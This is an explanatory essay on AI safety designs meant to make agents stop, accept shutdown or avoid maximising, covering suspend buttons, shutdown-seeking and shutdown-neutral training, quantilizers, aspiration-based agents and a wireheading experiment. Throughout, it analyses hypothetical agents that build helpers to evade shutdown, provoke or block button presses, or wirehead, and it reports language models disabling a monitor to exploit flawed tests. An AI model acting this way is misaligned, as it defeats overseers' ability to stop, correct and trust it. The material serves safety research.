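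Another option would be to inspect each helper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires any subagents and successors to obey shutdown commands. It also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent is still safe, although inspection is feasible over a limited period.

### A judge who sees the later world

If helpers didn't exist and the agent had a clear boundary, "off" would be easy to define. As one commenter on Linsefors's proposal noted, the agent would be off if all its future outputs were zero. Linsefors wanted a definition that included helpers, and the best she found relies on human judgement. The AI counts as off at time $T$ if a person at the start, shown the state of the world at $T$, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors were off. Her agent then maximises

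$$U(T) - \lambda T + P(\text{off at } T)$$

Because the judge comes from the start of the project, the agent can't gain by bribing or threatening people later. The judge can also recognise kinds of helper that no formal definition anticipated. If the agent has a 1% doubt about its task, a helper can add at most 0.01 to its expected utility, so the agent will leave one running only if the chance that the judge would notice and object is less than 1%.

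That makes an obvious helper unattractive to the AI, but not a well-hidden one. Someone shown the entire state of the world would struggle to find one suspicious program among all the others. Linsefors would have preferred a definition that didn't depend on people's ability to judge this, or on the AI's ability to predict their judgement.

She suggests also asking whether the later world is significantly worse, or in greater danger, than the world at the start. A commenter objected that innocent-looking parts of the world could still combine to cause harm after $T$. For example, the AI might alter some physics data so that people later run an experiment that they believe is safe but that destroys the universe. The AI's influence would have done the damage even though no subagent was running. On this view, building a subagent is only one kind of unwanted lasting influence, so even a perfect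 definition of "off" wouldn't be enough.

### Why time is harder to delegate

A penalty on computation misses the office program because it counts only the agent's own computation. Linsefors's penalty on physical time keeps rising no matter who does the work. If a job takes 20 days at a penalty of 0.01 per day, the total is 0.2 whether the agent does the job or hands it to an equally fast helper. The designer doesn't need to know that the helper exists.

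Delegation still benefits the agent if it saves time, as extra machines do. A hundred helpers that finished in a day would reduce the penalty to 0.01.

The penalty also stops at $T$, but a helper may keep running. In Linsefors's design, the agent's score depends only on the world at $T$, so the agent gains nothing from a helper's later work. It also gains nothing from stopping the helper, unless it is rewarded for being off. If the easiest way to make a helper is to copy the agent's goal without its clock, the copy may keep checking the widget for ever.

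Delegation becomes much more attractive if the designer scores the agent on how things turn out after $T$. If building a capable helper takes an hour, the agent can set $T$ one hour from now, incur a penalty of about 0.0004, and leave the helper to do 20 days' work. A commenter on Linsefors's proposal saw "create a subagent and turn yourself off" as a general weakness of such methods. He suggested rewarding the agent only for what it had achieved by $T$, which removes the benefit of leaving the job to a successor.

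### The suspend button

The designer can also write a stop button into the goal. In the MIRI transcript, Soares gives the broom a new utility function that depends on whether button $B$ is on:

$$U'_{broom} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full and } B \text{ is off} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty and } B \text{ is off} \\ 1 & \text{if the broom is suspended and } B \text{ is on} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

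Pressing the button is supposed to change the broom's goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended. But the broom may meet the technical definition of "suspended" while a child agent it has built fills the cauldron. Suppose the cauldron is empty and the broom is 99% sure that somebody has pressed the button. If it suspends itself, its expected score is 0.99. If it first builds a child that is certain to fill the cauldron, its expected score is 1, because it succeeds whether or not the button is on. The broom keeps working through a helper because of its remaining doubt, just as a finished agent keeps checking because it isn't certain it has succeeded.

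Even with a perfect definition of "suspended", the broom would have an incentive to influence whether people press the button. If it has a 90% chance of filling the cauldron and is certain it can suspend itself, a press raises its expected score from 0.9 to 1, so it has a reason to provoke one. If filling the cauldron were the easier task, it would try to prevent a press.

Soares considers correcting this by adding a number, $\theta$, to the score for suspension:

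$$\theta = \max E[U_{normal}] - \max E[U_{suspend}]$$

In the example, $\theta$ is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$, so the broom expects 0.9 either way and has no reason to influence the button. Unfortunately, this broom is mathematically equivalent to one that assigns zero probability to anyone pressing the button. It won't tamper with the button, but it will let someone delete the code that responds to the button, or will build subagents that ignore it. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that let people switch between the two goals and gave the system a reason to keep the switch working but no reason to control it.

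Later proposals claim to do better. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that, under certain conditions, has an incentive not to build unstoppable subagents and to protect the part of its reward that governs shutdown. Hudson lets the agent refuse an update or shutdown without penalty, then scores each action as if the agent had refused, with a small bonus for not refusing. The agent then gains nothing by resisting shutdown in other ways, as long as doing so has at least some downside.

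Hudson tested a version of this with three language models, using instructions alone. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and said they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. With the modified goal, the rate was 1.0%. This is good evidence that the models could follow the modified goal when someone explained it to them, but it doesn't test whether training would instil that goal.

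### An AI that wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson make shutdown the agent's only final goal, instead of a second goal that a button activates. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises earlier work on the same basic idea, in which the agent's reward is zero in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else. Such an agent heads straight for shutdown, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

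The barriers to shutdown are meant to get useful work from the agent. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step it stays on. The switch is in a safe that would take the agent 500 steps to crack, but people will open the safe once it finishes a task that takes 20 steps. The agent does the task because that is the quickest way to the switch.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits for giving an AI agent the goal of being shut down. The goal is easy to specify and to reward in training, because trainers can give the agent a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button, or define shutdown as its computing falling below a threshold. The same goal also works for any task, from making paperclips to writing software. They concede that the agent might learn to value pressing the button instead of being shut down, and then disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. The agent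 could also meet a computing threshold by moving its work to a helper.

Another claimed benefit is that the AI is unlikely to over-verify or overproduce, which is called entrenchment. Once it has shut down, it can't do anything, and it can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because having any belief shows that it is still running.

This stops the agent from checking after it succeeds but leaves it a reason to prepare beforehand. An agent that wants to stay off for ever may worry that people will restart it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that it might do serious harm to make sure nobody ever could. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown may set up defences to protect itself while off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to disempower people first would be less reliable than simply shutting down, and that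 people who noticed the attempt could let the agent have its shutdown. Their reply is strong if the agent can reach the switch and wants to be off soon, but weaker if the agent is patient and powerful enough to expect little resistance.

The third benefit is a trip wire for dangerous abilities. If the agent learns to hack and can open the safe in five steps, it opens the safe and shuts itself down instead of using the skill on anyone else. People lose the work but learn that the agent has become more capable. Designers worried about internet access could put the shutdown instructions on a website, and those worried about escape could put the button outside a locked room.

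The main objection is that the agent might provoke people into shutting it down. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, people ask an AI for cute pictures of animals and it produces disturbing ones instead. In the numerical example, if five steps of bad behaviour make people switch the agent off, it will prefer behaving badly to completing a 20-step task. This could make the agent dangerous, or merely useless because people keep having to shut it down.

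They answer that such a failure shows only that people designed the agent's surroundings badly, and that people can try again because the failure ends in shutdown. One improvement is a slow shutdown, in which people reduce the agent's computing power until it can barely run and can't do anything to speed up the process. If the shutdown takes 50 steps, misbehaving keeps the agent on for 55 steps, while doing the task keeps it on for only 20, so it does the task.

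This works for unpleasant pictures, which people can tolerate for a while. It works less well if the agent threatens a power station, because people will then want to shut it down immediately, and a quick shutdown is the agent's goal. The agent may also predict this reaction.

Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to test the training process, and then deploying AIs with other goals. People could then use the deployed systems without this risk of provocation, but would lose the trip wire.

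They say in a footnote that an AI that must make paperclips before it can shut down may build specialised helpers that don't want to shut down, but they expect it to avoid this because it faces the same difficulty as human designers in making a new AI safe, and shutdown-seeking is a safe design for almost any task. However, the AI needs its helpers to behave only until it reaches the switch, and has no reason to care what they do afterwards.

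### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley and colleagues try to train agents that neither seek nor avoid shutdown. Such an agent should have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proves that this pattern, together with other conditions, implies a form of neutrality about when shutdown comes.

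Their training method is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same small game many times, and a run earns less if the agent has often chosen runs of that length before. In the $i$th game of a series, the reward for a coin worth $c$ is

$$\rho^{\,N - (i-1)/k} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

where $\rho$ is 0.9, $N$ is the number of earlier games in the series with the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a game of that length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in all four games so far. In the fifth game, the multiplier is 0.81 for a long game and about 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't tell which game it is playing, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is to choose each length half the time and collect as many coins as possible either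 way.

In the main gridworld, a game lasted four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The longer game gave it time to reach the most valuable coin. The experimenters scored neutrality from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing each length equally often. They scored usefulness as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available at the length it chose, with later coins counting slightly less.

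| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. In another gridworld, where one length offered a better coin, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the better coin was worth no more than ten times the other. A threshold of 0.5 is loose, because an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time scores about 0.5.

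An agent might be willing to toss a coin to choose between staying on and shutting down. Thornley and colleagues don't expect it to do this in the real world, where its actions change only how likely it is to run for different lengths of time. An agent willing to let a coin decide has no good reason to use resources to bias the coin, so it shouldn't use them to resist shutdown. The argument is plausible but depends on further assumptions about how advanced agents choose, and Thornley and colleagues call it somewhat speculative.

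An online summary of later work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports that larger reinforcement-learning agents also became neutral, and that in new gridworlds they were 11% or 17% more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers also trained four language models. In an update of 7 October 2026, they said that some of their earlier language-model results were partly due to the order of the options, and that they had repeated the experiments with larger models and random ordering.

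Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a neutral agent may give up a long, productive run for a short one and still get the maximum usefulness score. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that always chooses the long run collects 100, while a neutral agent averages 50.5. Thorstad thinks the evidence that advanced agents would resist shutdown during a catastrophe is too weak to justify this loss without further support.

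Hudson objects that these agents treat staying on after a shutdown command as certain, even when the chance is tiny. Because they rank plans separately for each length of run, they plan for a long run as carefully when it is very unlikely as when it is probable. An agent with a deadline has a similar fault when it acts as if it still had time, however late it is by its clocks.

Neutrality also doesn't stop an agent from wasting resources before shutdown. Suppose the paperclip agent has a computer until morning and can either stand idle or run more tests. Both plans last equally long, so it may still prefer the tests. It shouldn't spend resources to keep the computer on after morning, but it needs a separate resource penalty to make it leave the computer idle overnight.

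Neutral agents might also build helpers that aren't neutral. In an online discussion, a defender of the approach admitted that this is hard to rule out but argued that the easiest helper to make is a copy, which would also be neutral. Changing a copy's goals without damaging its abilities would probably require training, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide the training from people. The paperclip agent's office program isn't a copy or a trained model, so this argument doesn't cover it, though people could still notice and stop it.

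## Choosing actions without maximising

The penalties described so far change the agent's score, but the agent still looks for the plan that scores highest, even if that plan exploits a gap in the score. A designer can instead leave the score unchanged and change how the agent uses it to choose a plan.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed one such rule in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's agent, a quantilizer, picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one.

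### A random pick from the top one per cent

The designer gives the agent a base distribution $P$ and a fraction $q$. The base distribution assigns each action a probability and should describe fairly safe behaviour, such as what a person would do in the agent's place. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and works down from the top until the base probabilities add up to $q$. It then picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If $M$ is the expected utility at which it stops, the probability that it picks action $a$ is

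$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} P(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ scores above } M \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ scores below } M \end{cases}$$

Actions that score exactly $M$ share the remaining probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a full formula that handles such ties.

When $q$ is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions with nonzero base probability. To apply the rule with $q$ at 1%, a program can draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution, rank them, and pick one of the best 100 at random. If $q$ is one in a million, the program has to draw millions of actions, which may take too much computing.

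The rule limits harm that the designer hasn't identified. Let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ causes, which can be any number from zero upwards. The agent never picks an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does, so

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a P(a)\,c(a)$$

The agent's expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. If $q$ is 1%, a ruinous act with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the agent's. The harm can include everything that follows from an action, such as damage done by a helper the agent builds, so the designer doesn't have to define what counts as a subagent.

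Taylor also proved that no other rule gives a higher expected utility while keeping this limit for every possible kind of harm. A rule that picked some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution would break the limit if that action were the only harmful one. So each action $a$ can have a probability of at most $P(a)/q$. An agent gets the highest expected utility within these limits by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1.

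*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also warns that adjusting the fraction $q$ is risky, because lowering it seems to improve the agent's performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, lowering $q$ from 1% to 0.01% raises the limit on the probability of the ruinous act from one in 10,000 to one in 100. If $q$ were one in a million, the agent could choose the act every time.

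One critic thinks quantilizers are no better than limiting how much an AI can output. If the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions, a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser whose plan must fit into $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, about seven bits when $q$ is 1%. This is a good objection to base distributions of that kind, but a weaker one to a distribution drawn from human behaviour, where an easily described plan, such as emptying a bank account, can still be very rare.

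### Many small choices

The limit applies to a single choice, so an agent that makes many choices can exceed it. Suppose a ruinous plan has five steps, and a person would take each step one time in ten. The whole plan then has a base probability of one in 100,000. With $q$ at 10%, an agent that picks among whole plans carries it out at most one time in 10,000. An agent that applies the same rule separately at each step could take all five steps with certainty.

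Taylor's own example is a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with both equally likely in the base distribution. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. With $q$ at 50%, the trading program may make either trade every minute, so the limit on each trade wouldn't rule out a sequence that encoded a dangerous AI. Taylor didn't expect quantilizing each trade separately to produce this result, but her example shows that designers can't safely assume that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice.

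Picking among whole plans avoids the problem, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy found a more practical method for an agent that moves through a finite set of states, such as the positions of a robot and the objects around it. She assumed that each state might carry an unknown penalty. The agent maximises

$$E[R] - \eta \, \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

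where $R$ is its reward and $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time it spends in state $s$, with later time counting less. $Z_\sigma(s)$ is the same share for a reference policy, such as a person's behaviour, and $\eta$ sets how cautious the agent is. The fraction appears because, in the worst case, the whole unknown penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference policy.

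Kosoy proved that a computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But the agent needs an accurate model of its world, with states that include whatever causes the harm. Her method would cover Taylor's trading program if each state included the record of past trades, though the number of states would then be astronomical.

### Whose behaviour to copy

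The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and the most natural source for that distribution is human demonstrations. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey argues that teachers may forget to include some failures in a reward function but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. Any failure they leave out should therefore be rare in their own behaviour, and a quantilizer can make it at most $1/q$ times as common.

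That reasoning is sound for work that people already do, but weaker for an agent with abilities no person has, because nobody has demonstrated how to use them safely. Taylor also pointed out that ordinary human actions may do great harm and great good through remote consequences that people can't foresee, and that the two might cancel out. A quantilizer could keep much of the expected harm and lose the benefit that offset it.

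A base distribution can also be too cautious. *Mild optimization* describes a quantilizer that measures outcomes against what would happen if it did nothing. If good long-term outcomes are very unlikely without the quantilizer's help, it would tend to fall short of them. For example, a quantilizer asked to cure a disease might do no better than a fairly good ordinary laboratory.

Nobody has settled how to build such an agent either. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem, and the reference page *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build.

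### The quantilizer after its last paperclip

Suppose a designer records what human workers do after finishing each of 1,000 batches of paperclips, when they are 99% sure the batch is sound. For 900 batches, they go home without checking. They check 90 batches once, nine batches ten times, and one batch 100 times. As in the halving example, each check halves the remaining doubt and carries no penalty. The table compares these workers with two quantilizers that use the workers' behaviour as the base distribution.

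| Further checks | Workers | Quantilizer, $q$ = 10% | Quantilizer, $q$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Average number | 0.28 | 2.8 | 19 |

Neither quantilizer simply stops. Both rank actions by the probability of success, however small the improvement, so the workers who check most rank highest. But Taylor's limit applies to checks too, so with $q$ at 10%, the agent can make at most ten times as many checks as the workers do on average. It also won't turn the planet into a computer to count its paperclips if no worker would do anything like that.

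A resource penalty improves the ranking. If each check lowers the score by 0.001, one check ranks first and going home ranks second, slightly ahead of ten checks. The quantilizer with $q$ at 1% then always makes exactly one check.

Sources disagree more about whether a quantilizer would build a maximiser. *Mild optimization* calls satisficers reflectively consistent, because they approve of their own way of choosing, but not reflectively stable. It considers quantilizers some progress because they are less ready to become or build maximisers. *Embedded Agency* doubts that the design would last, because a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents.

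Both claims can be right, depending on how common maximisers are in the base distribution. If a worker would build a powerful one only one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% would build one at most one time in 10,000. But if the base distribution comes from programmers, and 2% of their programs contain a routine that picks the highest-scoring option, the quantilizer could include such a routine every time. Quantilizing therefore protects better against a rare and drastic step than against ordinary code that gradually makes the agent, or its successor, search harder.

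### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig of PIK, a research institute in Potsdam, wants agents to choose actions without looking for the highest score. He leads SatisfIA, a project on agents whose goals are constraints called aspirations. In the simplest case, the agent has to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target.

If the target is 10 and two actions have expected values of 6 and 14, the agent chooses each with a probability of one half. In general, for a target $T$ between a lower value $L$ and a higher value $H$, it chooses the higher one with probability

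$$\frac{T - L}{H - L}$$

Armstrong's agents with a target range relied on the same kind of mixture. The SatisfIA researchers add a method for meeting the target over many steps. Before it starts, the agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each state. As it works, it sets a new target for the next step. *Aspiration-based designs* (2024) proves that the method meets any achievable target if the agent's model of the world is correct.

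The researchers illustrate their framework with an agent that shops for apples. Public transport gives it a two in three chance of reaching the market, where it can buy three apples or six. If it misses the market, it comes home with none. The trip can therefore yield between two and four apples on average, and a target of three is halfway along that range. If the agent reaches the market, it sets its new target halfway along the range there, at 4.5. If it doesn't, its new target is zero. The average is still right:

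$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 4.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 = 3$$

Suppose an agent can travel to the market in a way that fails a third of the time, leaving it with no apples. If it arrives, it tosses a coin to decide whether to buy three apples or six. It could instead walk, which always works, and buy three apples. Both plans have an expected value of three apples, although the first is riskier.

An agent can also meet its target on average while risking disaster. Heitzig and his colleagues imagine an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. If it mixed the two most extreme plans, it might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. A target doesn't prevent waste either, because an agent that needs ten paperclips could make 1,000 and melt down 990.

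### Targets for resources as well as results

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once, so the designer can include resource use in the aspiration. In their example, an agent has to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. If $o$, $a$ and $c$ are the expected numbers of oranges and apples and the expected total price, the acceptable combinations are

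$$o, a \geq 0, \qquad c \leq o + a = 10$$

For $d$ quantities, the agent uses $d+1$ reference policies whose expected results surround an acceptable point. At each step it selects several candidate actions, including some that move the expected result in different directions, then picks one at random, with probabilities that keep the average result acceptable.

Unlike a target for apples alone, a ceiling like this rules out plans that are wasteful on average. But a plan that spends 1,000 euros one time in 100 and nothing otherwise also spends ten euros on average. The designer has to set a target for the variation in spending too, or give the agent another reason to avoid such plans.

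Many plans usually meet an aspiration, so Dima and colleagues favour the safer ones. One of their measures of danger is how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, which is loosely related to power. Another is how far the agent departs from a default policy. The agent chooses an action with danger score $g$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta g}$, so safer actions are more likely but not certain. If the score is the number of extra checks, $\beta$ is 1, and the options are none, one, ten and 100, the agent makes no checks 73% of the time and one check nearly all the rest of the time. Dima and colleagues advise against simply choosing the action with the lowest score, because that would make the agent optimise an imperfect measure.

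Such measures can fail if they look only one step ahead. The SatisfIA researchers tested simple rules for avoiding extreme actions on an agent that had to pick 14 apples in a week, with a limit of six a day. One rule made it pick six on each of the first two days. Another made it pick none for four days, so it had to pick six a day at the end.

Whether an aspiration-based agent stops after making its last paperclip depends on how the designer words the target. If the target is at least a 95% probability of success, an agent that is 99% sure it has succeeded may stop, but it may also keep checking, as a satisficer may. If the target is exactly 95%, the agent's probability of success is too high, and it could meet the target by destroying the paperclips about 4% of the time. Dima and colleagues note that an agent that starts with only a minimum can acquire an upper limit as it passes its targets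 forward, so it avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would. The upper limit also makes deliberate failure possible.

The design doesn't yet address whether the agent would build a maximiser. The SatisfIA researchers recognise that an agent might get others to do its maximising, but leave a rule against this outside the scope of their project. The agent has to work out what the best possible policy would achieve in order to find out which targets it can achieve. It therefore already has much of what it would need to build a maximiser, and only its rule for choosing actions keeps it from following that policy itself.

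### Paying to depart from habit

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, wanted to describe decision-makers with limited time and computing power. Their example is an antelope that would be eaten before it had compared every escape route. They start with the agent's default behaviour $p_0$, which gives each action a probability, and penalise the agent for moving away from it. The agent chooses new probabilities $p$ to maximise

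$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent keeps to its default behaviour and grows as it departs from it. The solution is

$$p^*(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $U(a)$ and substitute the result into the first expression, which becomes

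$$\frac{1}{\beta} \ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p^*(a)}$$

The agent can't change the first term. The second sum is another divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$. The best choice is therefore $p^*$.

When $\beta$ is zero, the agent follows its habits, and as $\beta$ grows, it comes closer to maximising. Ortega and Braun relate $\beta$ to how much an agent searches, using an urn of numbered balls that works much like Kinniment's ticket machine. In their example, subtracting 0.02 for each draw makes it best to stop after about 35 draws. But Ortega and Braun assume that the agent searches at random until its resources run out, because calculating when to stop could be harder than the original problem.

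An agent that draws 100 actions from its default behaviour and takes the best can choose any given action at most 100 times as often as it would by default, which is the same as Taylor's limit for a quantilizer with $q$ at 1%.

An agent with an information cost takes account of how much a check would improve its score, whereas a quantilizer only ranks its options. Suppose the agent behaves by default like the human workers, and $\beta$ is 100. Once it is 99% sure of success, further checks can add at most 0.01 to its score, so they can become at most about 2.7 times ($e^{100 \times 0.01}$) as likely as they are by default. It stops at once 84% of the time and makes 0.62 checks on average, compared with the workers' 0.28. If $\beta$ is 10,000, it almost never stops at once and makes about 20 checks on average.

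The same formula gives much less protection before the job is done, when the agent has more to gain. With $\beta$ at 100, an action that raises the score by 0.2 becomes nearly 500 million times as likely relative to one that adds nothing. If building a maximiser raises the score that much, and the default probability of building one is one in a million, the agent is almost certain to build it unless another plan scores about as well. After the job is done, the chance is less than three in a million. So the design restrains the agent well when it has little left to gain, but the agent may already have built the maximiser by then.

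For scores between 0 and 1, the designer can match the quantilizer's hundredfold limit by setting $\beta$ to about 4.6, since $e^{4.6}$ is about 100. The agent then checks finished work hardly more than the workers do, but it also puts less effort into the job. Ortega and Braun allow a different $\beta$ for each decision, so a designer could lower it once the job is done, but this would require a test for whether the job is done. The agent could also again gain by preparing before it finished.

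### Being a maximiser and looking like one

A reader of Heitzig's *My lab's small AI safety agenda* doubted that an agent could avoid maximising at all. The reader argued that if an agent refuses a circle of trades that would leave it poorer, a utility function can describe its goal. The useful question would then be which function the agent maximises.

Heitzig accepts that such a function always exists for a deterministic program but calls this a mathematical triviality. If a program turns input $x$ into output $P(x)$, one can define

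$$f(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = P(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Whatever the program does, its output then always has the highest $f$. But nobody could write this function without first knowing how the program behaves. Heitzig argues that being equivalent to a maximiser is different from being one. He is concerned with agents whose behaviour comes from a search, by the agent or by its training, for the highest value of some function.

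This answers the charge that his design is incoherent. A function written afterwards fits an agent that refuses more steel as well as one that seeks it, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to seek more. On Heitzig's definition, however, quantilizers and agents with an information cost still optimise, because they maximise a modified reward. Even Dima and colleagues' algorithm solves small maximisation problems when it sets its probabilities. The SatisfIA researchers permit this kind of optimisation if it concerns the agent's own policy and not only the state of the world.

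Another reader thought the real problem was a capable agent with the wrong goals, whether or not it maximised anything. The reader argued that a world that was 10% paperclips, with the rest made of other things people didn't care about, would be no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig replied that people might survive an agent that turned only 10% of the world into paperclips. He considers avoiding maximisation necessary for safety but not sufficient, and also wants to stop any agent from acquiring too much power. A common worry is that even an agent with a modest goal might keep improving its chances of achieving it. Heitzig answers that his designs set the required probability of success well below 100%.

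He agrees that power would help agents with many kinds of goal, but says he has not seen a formal argument that non-maximisers would be as likely to pursue it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* offers part of one by extending earlier results about maximisers to other ways of choosing. Suppose 100 outcomes are equally likely in the base distribution, and 90 of them require the agent to stay switched on. For a goal chosen at random, a quantilizer with $q$ at 10% will stay on about 90% of the time, because most of the outcomes it might favour require it to stay on. The result depends on which outcomes the base distribution includes, so it applies less to an agent that imitates careful people. The SatisfIA researchers reply that explicit safety criteria, rather than chance, should decide between acceptable plans.

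Heitzig illustrates the benefit of avoiding maximisation with a request for a flight. The cheapest one might be in a small propeller plane that has no seat belts and that the passenger has to fly. He would rather have an agent that finds a flight within set limits on price and time and with the necessary safety equipment. One reader replied that he would be annoyed if he set a limit of $500 and the agent booked a flight for $499 when an equally good one cost $400. The agent would have met every constraint but wasted $99. A soft preference for lower prices would make that less likely without requiring the agent to search for the cheapest flight.

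## What tests on learning agents and language models show

The arguments so far mostly concern agents that choose actions using a written utility function. Few trained systems work this way. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward for training, but the trained agent need not calculate it when it acts. A language model agent usually gets its goal as a few sentences in a prompt.

Such a system may carry on too long because doing so scores better, as in the halving example, or out of a habit left over from training, even though this lowers its score. A resource penalty deals with the first cause directly, because it changes which plan scores highest. It may or may not change a habit that the system already follows despite the lower score.

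Few experiments address these questions. One reason, according to *Mild optimization*, is that some central worries, such as a mild optimiser building a maximiser, are hard to reproduce in current machine learning or to represent faithfully in a toy problem. Most available tests study simpler questions, such as whether an agent with a limited goal learns to behave as if the goal were limited.

### A button that satisfies every need

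In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used a reward simple enough to calculate how well an agent could do, which made it possible to tell a rewarding exploit from a bad habit. In a small simulated grid, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It earns a reward of nearly 1 if it gets there quickly.

It also earns a homeostatic reward. The agent has three needs, which are to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to a maximum of 1. The agent's overall drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. At each step the agent earns the amount by which $D$ falls, or loses the amount by which it rises. Over a whole run of $T$ steps, everything between the start and the end cancels:

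$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \leq 0.75$$

The agent can't collect more relief than the need it started with, however it behaves. Designers might expect this limit to make the reward safe from abuse, since the agent has so little to gain.

Metoyer then gave the agent a button that resets all three needs to zero. Pressing it at the start earns the full 0.75, but pressing it again at the next step earns nothing because the needs haven't had time to grow. The best plan is to press the button once or twice and also do the task. An agent that pressed once and then took the shortest route to the goal would have scored at least 1.477 in each of 200 sampled layouts with slowly growing needs, with later rewards counted slightly less. An agent that never reached the goal could score at most 0.75.

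The agents Metoyer trained with PPO did much worse than this. The table shows in how many of 20 training runs the agent learned the task. PPO often includes a step that rescales its estimates of how good each action was, and Metoyer ran the first task with and without this step. The second task also involves a key and a locked door.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Learned without the button | Learned with the button |
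|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| Key, door and goal | 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| Key, locked door and ball | 1/160 | On | 20 | 0 |

In the first task with rescaling, agents given only the task reward learned the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding a satisfaction reward that agents could trigger themselves was therefore worse than adding none. On a simplified grid, Metoyer calculated that the button was worth only 0.012 to an ideal agent when needs grew slowly.

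Metoyer calls the behaviour wireheading, the usual name for an agent tampering with its own reward signal. These agents ended up acting almost at random, though, rather than preferring the button to everything else, as the name suggests. A likely reason is that pressing the button removes most of the reward for picking up the key, which would otherwise guide the agent to the goal. Without a press, an agent that picks up the key after ten steps relieves a need of about 0.56 and earns roughly 0.32. If it pressed the button at the start, the need has only reached 0.06, and the same pick-up earns about 0.004. An agent that picks among its seven actions at random presses the button about once every seven steps, so the need rarely grows large enough for the key to earn much.

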